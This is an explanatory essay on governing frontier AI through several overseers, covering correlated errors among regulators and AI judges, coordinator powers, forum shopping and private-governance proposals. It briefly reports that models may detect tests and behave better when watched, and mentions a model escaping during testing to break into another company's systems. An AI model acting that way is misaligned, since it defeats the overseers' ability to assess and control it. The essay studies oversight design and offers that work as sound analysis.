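Suppose one overseer finds that a new model is safe to release, while another finds that thieves could easily steal its weights. A coordinator that can only call meetings may help them understand each other, but it cannot make either change its decision. The developer could wait months for an answer, or release the model while the overseers are still arguing.

A coordinator with the power to decide can end disputes between the bodies, but it also becomes the single point of failure that having several bodies was meant to avoid. Anyone who wants to release a dangerous model then has to persuade, bribe or replace only the coordinator's leaders.

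Capture is a plausible danger. When the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts about the future of AI, one of their main fears was that AI laboratories would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. A strong coordinator can also fail without anyone capturing it, as the WTO's appeals body did.

The two versions of the certification plan involve the same choice. If each government decides how to respond when a country loses its certificate, the coordinator's finding may have little effect. If every member has to cut off trade, the finding has great force, even when it is mistaken or politically motivated.

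### Limited powers

A coordinator can have partial authority. It could, for example, decide which overseer is responsible for a case but have no say in the result. France's Tribunal des conflits has played this role for courts since the nineteenth century. It decides whether a case belongs to the ordinary courts or to the separate courts that hear claims against the state. Its judges come in equal numbers from the highest court of each system, so neither side controls it.

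A well-known French case shows the limit of this power. A man called Rosay was hurt when the private car he was travelling in hit an army vehicle. The ordinary court blamed the army driver and the administrative court blamed the driver of the private car, so neither awarded him anything. In 1932 parliament let the Tribunal decide such cases itself. AI overseers could similarly leave an injured person without compensation if one blamed the model for an accident and another blamed the company that used the model.

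A coordinator that decides which overseer handles a case can also influence the result. If everyone knows that one overseer is lenient, the coordinator can help a developer by assigning its case to that overseer. Clear written rules for assigning cases would make this harder. And when the law intends two overseers to examine the same model as a backup, deciding which one is responsible does not settle a disagreement between them.

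A power to order temporary halts would fit that situation better. The coordinator could delay a release for, say, 60 days while the overseers ran more tests, but it could not approve the model or ban it permanently. Similarly, under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a US president can ask a court to suspend a strike or lockout for 80 days if it threatens national health or safety, but cannot impose a settlement. A suspension reopened the West Coast ports in 2002, and the two sides reached a deal before it expired. In 1962, East Coast dockworkers went back on strike when the 80 days ended.

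Halts can therefore give people time to agree, but they do not guarantee agreement. A captured coordinator could also use halts to hold back one company while its competitor released a similar model. The law could limit this by allowing only one halt per model, unless the overseers asked for another, and by requiring the coordinator to publish its reasons.

The survey participant's idea of a time limit suggests that the law could set in advance what happens if the overseers still disagree when a halt ends. The coordinator would then only have to track the deadline. A rule that kept the model off the market would let the stricter overseer win every dispute, while a rule that allowed its release would give the developer a reason to drag out the tests. For models that might do irreversible harm, keeping them off the market is safer, though the developer should be able to appeal to a court.

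A coordinator could have the weaker power to demand a response to its recommendations. The European Systemic Risk Board, which the EU set up after the 2008 financial crisis, can make recommendations to national authorities but cannot give them orders. The authorities must act on the recommendations or explain why they have not. An AI coordinator with this power could expose an overseer that ignored a warning, but an overseer that did not mind criticism could keep ignoring it.

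The coordinator's powers would work better together than separately. It could assign new cases under published rules, order one short halt when overseers disagreed about safety, and leave the final result to the law's default. A captured coordinator could still do harm by delaying a safe model or assigning cases unfairly, but it could not release a model once an overseer with the power to refuse it had done so.

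## Whether several overseers make independent mistakes

A dangerous model stays off the market only if at least one overseer with the power to block it notices the danger. Three overseers are more likely to notice than one, but how much more likely depends on whether they tend to miss the same dangers.

The argument for duplicating public bodies, which the political scientist Martin Landau made in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), predates AI governance. He described an airliner that landed safely with a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft, and he thought that public agencies needed backups too. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his warning that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error.

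### Three overseers and one model

Suppose, for illustration, that three overseers must all approve a model, and that each wrongly approves a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all three approve a dangerous model is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. This is a hundredth of the risk with a single overseer.

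If any one approval is enough, the dangerous model stays off the market only when all three overseers refuse it. That happens 72.9% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the chance of a wrong approval is 27.1%, nearly three times the chance with a single body.

The results are reversed for a safe model. Suppose each overseer also wrongly refuses a safe model 10% of the time. If all must approve, one mistaken refusal blocks the model, which happens 27.1% of the time. If one approval is enough, the model is wrongly blocked only 0.1% of the time. Under a majority rule, each kind of mistake happens 2.8% of the time.

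The best rule therefore depends on how the harm of approving a dangerous model compares with the harm of blocking a safe one. If a tenth of the models that developers submit are dangerous, a unanimity rule lets through an average of 0.1 dangerous models in every 1,000 submissions and blocks 244 safe ones. A majority rule lets through 2.8 and blocks 25. Unanimity therefore blocks about 81 more safe models for each additional dangerous one it stops. That tradeoff may be worthwhile when the danger is a pandemic, but not when it is a chatbot that gives poor legal advice.

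### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a general form of the problem with letting one approval suffice. Several people each judge whether an action would be good for everyone, and any of them can carry it out alone. A harmful action then goes ahead if just one of them is too optimistic about it. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 one landowner did, thinking that a few would do little harm.

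In the mathematical version, each person's estimate equals the action's true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of mistaking the action for a good one, and the chance that at least one of four people goes ahead is about 50%. Nobody in the model is selfish, and each person is as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it.

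The same problem arises in reverse when an action needs everyone's consent, because any one member can block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes of the UN Security Council's permanent members as an example. A unanimity rule for AI models would block so many safe ones for the same reason.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence before acting, or allow for the possibility that they are the outlier. In one version of the model, someone deciding alone should act if their estimate is above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 when two people could act and to 1 when four could. By the same reasoning, an overseer with a veto should hesitate to use it when the others see no problem. But the model counts gains and losses equally. If a wrong approval could be catastrophic, an overseer that dropped its objection because the others saw no problem would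 remove the protection it was there to provide.

There is also a historical objection to discouraging people from acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record does not support their principle.

### Common-cause failure

Multiplying the overseers' error rates makes sense only if their errors are independent. In engineering, this assumption has often been wrong. Downer (2009) explains in *When Failure is an Option* that engineers rely heavily on such multiplication to show that aircraft are safe. If one part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, two such parts that fail independently have a 1 in 100 million chance of failing together.

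Separate systems can fail together from a shared cause, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In 1982, all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 stopped over the Indian Ocean after the plane flew into volcanic ash, and they restarted only after it had dropped out of the cloud. The industry had thought such a failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In another case, several engines on a Lockheed L-1011 failed because the same staff had serviced all three and left out the same oil seals. The L-1011 is the closer parallel to AI oversight because its engines shared the people who checked them.

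Suppose that three AI overseers each err in 10% of cases, and that a fifth of those errors have a common cause, such as a flawed test that all three use. The shared cause makes all three err together in 2% of cases, while their other errors remain independent and rarely coincide. If all three must approve, the chance of a wrong approval is about 2%, compared with 0.1% if all their errors were independent.

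| Rule | Dangerous model approved, independent errors | Dangerous model approved, one-fifth of errors shared | Safe model refused, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 2.1% | 27.1% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Any one approval is enough | 27.1% | 24.1% | 0.1% |

Under the unanimity rule, three overseers are still about five times safer than one, but adding more would hardly help because the same flawed test would mislead them too. Fixing the test would help much more.

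Adding an overseer can also introduce new dangers. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, and a tenth of failures destroy the plane. Four engines are less likely than two to all stop, but there are more chances that one of them will fail in a way that destroys the plane. The risk of disaster is therefore about 3.9% with four engines and 2.8% with two. Similarly, an additional AI overseer could leak a model's weights.

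Engineers try to make failures more independent by building backup parts differently. Downer reports that this helps, but less than true independence would. Designers with similar training who receive the same description of a problem tend to produce similar solutions, and even very different parts may be exposed to the same storm.

Separate regulators can reach different conclusions from the same words. When the American and European aviation authorities certified the Boeing 747-400, they had identical rules about keeping backup wiring separate. The Europeans read theirs more strictly and made Boeing redesign the wiring late in the process, so two versions of the aircraft now exist. The case shows that a second overseer can add an independent judgement, and that this can be expensive. It doesn't show that the stricter reading prevented an accident.

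### What AI overseers share

AI overseers could easily use the same tests. If a model has seen the questions from a public test during training, its score will mislead everyone who relies on that test. Writing new questions solves this problem, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested, and Anthropic has acknowledged that its models may do so more often than it thinks. A model that behaves better whenever it detects a test could pass the tests of three overseers even if each wrote its own questions. Overseers would be more independent if they also used different kinds of evidence, just as some aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. One might run tests while another examined the model's internal workings and a third studied records of how it behaved in ordinary use.

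A harder problem is that most of the evidence comes from the developer. If a company's safety report leaves out a worrying result, three overseers who read the report will all miss it, however carefully they read. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report gave a second opinion on the company's reasoning but did not add independent evidence. For that, an overseer would need its own access to the model or to the company's staff.

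The overseers would also recruit from the same small group of experts, many of whom have worked at the same few companies or learned from one another. If nearly all of these experts think a certain kind of attack is impractical, the overseers might all fail to test for it.

### AI models as judges

Overseers with too few experts may use AI models to grade test answers or read long records of what a model did. Researchers know more about the shared errors of AI judges than about those of institutions, because they can give many models the same thousands of questions.

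Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, first needed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Simple agreement is misleading, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. An existing measure corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

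If the two models were actually both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each answer. A score of zero means the models are no more alike than independent models with the same accuracy.

They then gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, they measured each model's accuracy and its similarity to nine AI judges. In the other format, the models answered in their own words and the judges marked the answers right or wrong without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since accurate models tend to resemble good judges, but after Goel and colleagues controlled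 for accuracy the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a smaller Qwen model right on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B on only 67%, although on the multiple-choice version the Llama model had scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. This is worrying because people are likely to depend most on AI judges when models become too capable for people to check. But the finding is only a correlation, the study measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and the models it tested are now old.

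*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in a sample that included 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. In the smaller set, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. When a model acting as a judge makes the same mistake as the model it is marking, it marks the wrong answer as correct. As a result, the judges generally overrated models less accurate than themselves.

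More recent work has measured what this does to panels of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would have been expected to do this less than once. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Kohli used a standard formula to convert this into a number of independent votes:

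effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

For the nine judges, this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a similar set of sentences, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%. People also shared errors, but to a lesser extent, with figures of 4.0 to 5.8 on the same measure across three sets of questions.

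If the errors of the three overseers in the earlier example were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, and a common cause explained the correlation, the rate of wrong approvals under a unanimity rule would rise to about 4%. This is only a rough guide, because Kohli's questions were not about safety and many were ambiguous even to people.

Combining judges' votes by majority can also discard correct minority answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority often outvoted it. Letting a single objection halt a release would prevent the majority from overruling a correct objection, but it would also let one mistaken judge block a safe model.

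Using a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of AI judge and found that the two made many of the same errors, even with more advanced language models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that the usual statistical methods for identifying reliable judges from their agreement fail when the judges share errors, so overseers cannot rely on agreement alone. One partial solution is to check whether a judge accepts both a claim and its opposite, since it must be wrong about one of them.

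### Relying on the other checkers

Overseers can also become less careful because they know others are checking. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) summarises his three reasons: a single cause can defeat all the guards, each guard may make less effort, and people may take more risks because they feel protected.

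Norman uses NASA's Genesis spacecraft to illustrate how reviewers can put in less effort when many others are also checking. The spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. He suspects the fault got through partly because there were so many reviewers, but a smaller team might have missed it too.

In the example of the three overseers, if all must approve and their errors are independent, this loss of effort would have to be severe to cancel out the benefit of having three. They do worse than a single careful body only if each wrongly approves more than about 46% of dangerous models (0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 is about 10%), which is little better than a coin toss. Under a majority rule, they do worse once each wrongly approves more than about 20%. A majority rule blocks fewer safe models, but a much smaller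 loss of effort cancels out its benefit.

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes Sagan's model of the problem, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard makes every member of the force 15 percentage points less effective. With six guards, none is effective. If the same thing happened to the AI overseers, each of the three would miss 40% of dangerous models instead of 10%. With the common cause included, they would together approve 7.7% of dangerous models. One careful body would approve 10%, so the improvement is hardly worth the cost of two more agencies.

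Bunn showed that this result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 5% of its current level, the force quickly becomes almost completely effective and stays that way for any plausible number of guards. Adding guards can also make each one more effective. Guards may fight rather than run away if they have enough support, and a larger force can insist that nobody handles a critical task alone. An AI overseer might also be more willing to refuse a powerful company's model if it expected another body to back it up. Bunn noted that there were no public data on how strong any of these effects were.

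The simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three concerns. Common causes of failure could make additional guards counterproductive, and loss of effort made the system less efficient and the common causes more harmful. The simulation did not show that greater risk-taking made the system backfire.

Greater risk-taking could still matter for AI, because developers might test their own models less carefully if they expected three overseers to catch any problem. With independent errors and a unanimity rule, developers would have to submit 100 times as many dangerous models to cancel out the benefit of the two additional bodies. With the common cause, about five times as many would cancel it out. If the overseers had also relaxed as much as Sagan's guards, 30% more would be enough.

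Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, uses game theory to study when a government should give several agencies the same task. In his model, agencies have their own aims and choose how hard to work. Having several helps most when none of them shares the government's aims, and less when even one has similar aims. But if each leaves the effort to the others, several can achieve less than one. Ting also finds that a second agency may be unnecessary if the government can take the job away from the first. A legislature that fears its overseer will be captured could therefore consider whether it can credibly threaten to replace that overseer before paying for another.

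### Teams of AI agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied a similar loss of responsibility among AI agents. They asked Anthropic models to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Sometimes one agent did all the work, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight coders.

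The teams generally wrote less safe software than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and no more than about 5 for the two least capable. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

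Teams working on the sepsis software were less likely to test the complete program, notice the harm or try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the safety gap. Their role in the news recommender's safety gap was less clear.

Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, nor did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to put one coder in charge of safety, with the power to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements.

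This evidence is about software agents, not regulators. Every agent in a team used the same model and worked for the same manager, whereas independent overseers would have different staff and no common superior. Each coder was responsible for only one part of the program, so the teams were more like a government that divides oversight by function than one that has three bodies each examine the whole model. Srinivasan and colleagues also used another Claude model to identify the agents' behaviour, and it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots.

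### Measuring independence

Governments could try to measure how independent the overseers are. Bunn points out that American nuclear sites stage mock attacks with harmless weapons, which could show how guards perform in forces of different sizes. For AI, a government could give three overseers 100 test models, each with a planted flaw. If each overseer missed ten flaws and their errors were independent, any two would on average miss only one flaw in common. If all three missed the same six, they would almost certainly have a common weakness, and the government could look for it in their tests, evidence or training.

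Such exercises would have limits. Overseers might work harder if they knew they were taking part in one, as Bunn says of guards. The exercises would also cover only flaws somebody had thought to plant, and a common cause of failure can be something nobody has considered, as volcanic ash was in 1982.

Overseers could also protect their independence by recording their findings before they see one another's. They could then compare evidence, as Bostrom and colleagues recommend, and revise their findings if they gave reasons. If they discussed the model from the start, one confident but mistaken expert could persuade all three overseers, and nobody could tell afterwards that they had disagreed.

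## Whether developers could choose the most lenient overseer

Having several overseers adds little safety if a developer needs the approval of only one and can choose which. Even if the overseers make independent mistakes, developers will soon learn which approves most readily. Some researchers still want developers to have this choice. They think overseers that compete for developers will find cheaper and better ways to check AI, and that government can stop the competition from lowering standards.

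### Oversight in exchange for protection from lawsuits

The policy researcher Dean Ball proposes such a plan for the United States in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A legislature first creates a commission to license private overseers that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the industry. Each overseer publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer can choose one of these overseers or none. The chosen overseer audits the developer once a year and certifies it if it meets the standards.

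In return, a certified developer gains protection from tort claims, which are lawsuits over injury or lost property, when someone else misuses its model. If a fraudster used a certified model to empty people's bank accounts, the victims could sue the fraudster but not the developer. If the developer had no certificate, the victims could also sue it and try to prove it was careless.

A developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose this protection. The certificate would not block claims under other laws, such as civil rights laws, or claims over a developer's own use of a model. If a model escaped during testing and broke into another company's computers, as happened to Hugging Face in 2026, the victim could still sue.

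Ball compares AI to electricity. People do not expect to sue a power company when a criminal uses its electricity, and he thinks AI, like electricity, can be misused in endless ways. He also fears that, without his plan, judges and juries with no expertise would set the first AI safety standards case by case. But lawsuits are also a check on developers, so his plan would weaken the courts' oversight to attract developers to a private overseer.

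He wants the commission to license several private overseers so that they can experiment. One might specialise in models whose weights anyone can download, and another might use AI agents to monitor developers continuously. He also expects competition to keep down costs and complexity, which tend to grow under a single regulator.

### Ball's safeguards against falling standards

Ball recognises that developers might flock to the most lenient overseer. The commission would therefore audit and re-license each overseer periodically, and could revoke the licence of one that was negligent, for example by ignoring a developer's violations. All the developers that overseer had certified would then lose their protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. A developer would thus take a risk by joining careless competitors under a lax overseer.

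Suppose a lenient overseer saves a developer $50 million a year, and losing the protection would cost the developer $2 billion. Each of the overseer's clients has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster that leads the commission to revoke the overseer's licence. If the developer is the only client, its expected loss is $20 million a year, which is less than it saves. With five clients, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is about 4.9%, and the developer's expected loss rises to $98 million, which is more than it saves.

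The threat works only if developers believe it. In this example, developers would again do better under the lenient overseer if they thought the commission would carry out its threat less than about half the time. The commission might well hesitate if the overseer had certified most of the leading developers, because revoking its licence would expose almost the whole industry to lawsuits at once. The penalty would also probably come only after a disaster had revealed the negligence.

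To keep the private overseers independent, Ball suggests making their staff sell any shares in AI companies, barring people who recently worked in the industry from their boards, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. But the commission would mainly judge whether an overseer was technically able to do its work and would have no broad power to make rules, so each overseer would largely decide for itself what level of safety to require.

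### Regulatory markets

Ball drew on an older idea, regulatory markets, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In her latest version, *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026), government decides how much risk is acceptable and states that limit as an outcome developers must achieve. For example, it might require that an AI model not make a terrorist group more likely to develop a bioweapon than it would be with existing tools. Licensed private overseers, which she calls regulatory service providers, then work out which tests and procedures a developer needs to achieve that outcome.

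Every developer would have to hire a provider or face penalties, whereas under Ball's proposal developers could decline and accept the risk of being sued. Government would also have its own standard for judging the providers. A provider that could not show that its methods achieved the required outcome could lose its licence even if no disaster had happened.

Hadfield wants private providers because the companies that build frontier models hold most of the knowledge about them, and the science of testing the models isn't yet settled. Inventing better tests will take a lot of money and talent, which she thinks a market could attract more easily than a government agency could. Officials would still need some expertise, but they can judge whether a method works without inventing it. Providers would also have reason to tell the government when a competitor misrepresented a risk.

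She accepts that providers would want to please developers to win their business, but the risk of losing their licence, and with it their whole market, would limit this. With several providers, the government could suspend one without leaving its clients unsupervised. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers, has no competitor that could take over its work, although the 1938 law it operates under allowed for more than one such body.

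The plan is most convincing where results are frequent and visible. A government could compare the accident rates of self-driving cars under different providers and suspend the worst provider, but it can't do this with bioweapon attacks, because it hopes there will be none. Until an attack happened, a provider with weak tests could look as successful as one with strong tests, and its clients would have paid less.

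### Who gains from changing forum

Forum shopping means choosing the body most likely to decide in one's favour. Both countries and companies do it. Cihon and colleagues observe that success at it depends on power and that the United States has led most of the successful attempts.

Patent rules are an example of this. In the 1970s, the main patent treaty came under the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency. The treaty let each country decide whether to patent medicines, and a country that broke its rules faced little penalty. Developing countries wanted to loosen the rules further, and by the mid-1980s the talks had stalled. The United States and other rich countries, encouraged by drug, film and software companies, then took the subject to the world trade talks, where they had more bargaining power because other countries wanted to sell them goods. In 1988, the United States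 also put extra tariffs on some Brazilian products because Brazil did not patent medicines.

The resulting agreement, TRIPS, came into force with the WTO in 1995. It required members to offer patents of at least 20 years, including on medicines, though poorer countries had extra time to comply. A member that broke the rules could now face trade penalties. Developing countries responded by raising the issue of access to medicines at the World Health Organization and in UN human rights bodies. In 2001 they won a WTO declaration that supported their right to protect public health. The United States wrote stricter patent rules into trade agreements with individual countries.

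A frontier developer choosing an overseer would be more like the United States than Brazil, because it could pay lawyers to compare the overseers' rules and records. An overseer would also worry more if a frontier developer threatened to leave than if a small company did.

People who want stricter rules can also benefit from changing forums. In 1996, members of a UN weapons convention, who decided by consensus, could agree only to restrict landmines. Canada invited willing countries to negotiate separately, and 122 of them signed a ban in December 1997. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked an arms trade treaty at a conference that also required consensus. The treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority was enough, and it passed within a week by 154 votes to three.

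Both treaties bind only the countries that join. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left it because of the threat from Russia. Similarly, a strict AI overseer would have little effect if developers could decline its oversight. Having several overseers does more for safety when people outside the developer's management can choose among them. For example, if one overseer ignored an employee's warning about a model, the employee could take it to another.

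### Two supervisors and the same bank

Researchers have carefully measured how much overseers of American banks can differ when they apply the same rules. A state-chartered bank answers to both its state's supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. For many of these banks, the two supervisors take turns examining the bank, usually 12 or 18 months apart. Each rates the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), based on factors such as its capital, loans and management.

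Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* to compare the supervisors. Comparing banks that chose state supervision with banks that chose federal supervision would have been misleading, because riskier banks might prefer one or the other. Under the rotation, a bank's examiner depends on the calendar. The bank's finances may change between examinations, but there is no reason for them to be worse whenever it is a federal examiner's turn. A regular difference in ratings therefore points to a difference between the supervisors.

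Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Under federal supervision, banks also reported worse loans, more capital relative to their risks, and lower profits. This suggests that federal examiners made banks admit to problems they would otherwise have reported later or not at all.

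In states where supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid the government aid they received during the financial crisis. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of ratings, because the states may have differed in other ways that affected their banks.

Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that state supervisors were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at banks. State and federal supervisors gave different weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had different resources. Overseers can therefore apply identical rules differently without corruption, and rules against conflicts of interest would not remove the difference.

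The study shows that a more lenient option existed, but not that banks sought it out, because they could not choose who examined them next. Some banks did change supervisors, however. In March 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide exchanged its national bank charter for one that put it under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. The office was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. One of them, Washington Mutual, provided 12 to 15% of its revenue, according to a US Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history. In 2010, Congress voted to abolish the office and made it harder for a bank in trouble with one supervisor to move to another.

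### From thousands of banks to a few developers

AI overseers would probably differ in leniency too. A state agency might weigh a developer's jobs and taxes against the risks of its models, as state bank supervisors considered the local economy. But the size of the difference in AI is hard to predict from the finding that one bank supervisor downgraded banks twice as often as the other. Bank supervisors shared a rating scale and had decades of experience with failed banks. AI overseers have neither, so they could disagree more.

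The study also covered thousands of examinations, mostly of fairly small banks. With so few frontier developers, it would take many years to discover whether one overseer was consistently more lenient. In the meantime, a single bad decision about one of the most capable models could do great harm.

A private AI overseer might also depend on its clients more than any bank supervisor did. If six developers split evenly among three overseers, each overseer would have two clients and lose half its income if one left, a far larger share than Washington Mutual provided of its supervisor's income. Hadfield wants the law to make it easy for developers to switch overseers, who would not compete otherwise, but easy switching would also make a developer's threat to leave more believable.

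Governments could copy the rotation by having two overseers take turns with each developer. Developers could not then avoid the stricter overseer, and officials could compare the two overseers' decisions. The comparison would be less exact than in banking, because a developer may release several new models between one overseer's turn and the next. To tell whether differences in the decisions came from the overseers or the models, officials would sometimes need both overseers to examine the same model.

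### An industry watchdog

Developers could not choose a more lenient overseer if there were only one. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story from July, describes a White House plan for a single watchdog modelled on FINRA. The plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, would give AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger role in setting safety standards, and the watchdog would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The administration had not made the plan public, and it was unclear who would pay for the watchdog or what it would test.

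Under Demis Hassabis's proposal, the AI industry would fund a watchdog, a board of independent technical experts would review models, and the federal government would supervise the whole body. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States.

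Developers that cannot choose another overseer may put more effort into influencing the one they have. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry funding to the way bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, whose ratings lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. To limit industry influence, FINRA has more public members than industry members on its board, but the public members may acquire conflicts of interest over time. The article recommends separating the people who define safety from those who test for it. AI companies could pay for shared testing tools, but not for writing the standards.

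An independently funded watchdog would still need access to the models. Developers currently grant access one release at a time, at their own discretion and under confidentiality agreements. A watchdog on those terms could lose its access after a critical report, which would be almost as good for the developer as dismissing the watchdog.

The plan is also vague about who could dismiss the watchdog's leaders. Bloomberg's sources said the watchdog would report to the SEC, while the legal scholar Stavros Gadinis has written that it would report to a Treasury official. In either case the president would probably have indirect control, because he can dismiss Treasury officials and, since the Supreme Court's decision in June 2026, presumably SEC commissioners too. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) argues from the history of finance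 that industry bodies can have a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

### An independent standards board

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers an overseer that the president cannot control. He notes that AI companies already publish safety frameworks, describe the limits of their models and let some outsiders test them. In his view, they still lack an independent check that they do what they promise. He proposes a board to write a common standard and auditors to verify that each developer has met it.

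His model is the way international accounting standards are set. In 1973, professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write them, and the profession controlled it for over 25 years. The SEC would not recognise the committee's standards unless the committee changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it. The board's members worked full time, gave up their positions at other firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over who sat on the board, but no say in the standards it wrote. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

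Under this arrangement, companies can contribute money to the foundation, but no single company can choose the board's members or dismiss them for an unwelcome rule. Applied to AI, it would also remove one kind of forum shopping, since every developer would have to meet the same standard whichever auditor it used. However, accountants had been writing rules for companies' accounts long before 1973, and the international board still took 28 years to become independent. AI has no comparable body of rules to start from.

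A common standard would not stop developers from looking for a lenient auditor. In accounting, the company chooses and pays its own auditor. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in 2001. In 2002, the US Congress created a public board to inspect auditors and banned them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to independent members of its board. The company still pays the auditor, but its managers can no longer easily replace one who criticises them.

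### The auditors under the White House accord

Six companies promised to bring in outside auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The commitments are voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give them legal force.

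Each company will hire its own auditor by the end of December, but Stan reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also aims to have an independent committee of its board meet by 31 January to review whether the company is keeping its promises. If these committees hired the auditors and received their reports directly, the arrangement would resemble financial auditing after Enron. A company whose managers do the hiring can replace an auditor who finds too many problems.

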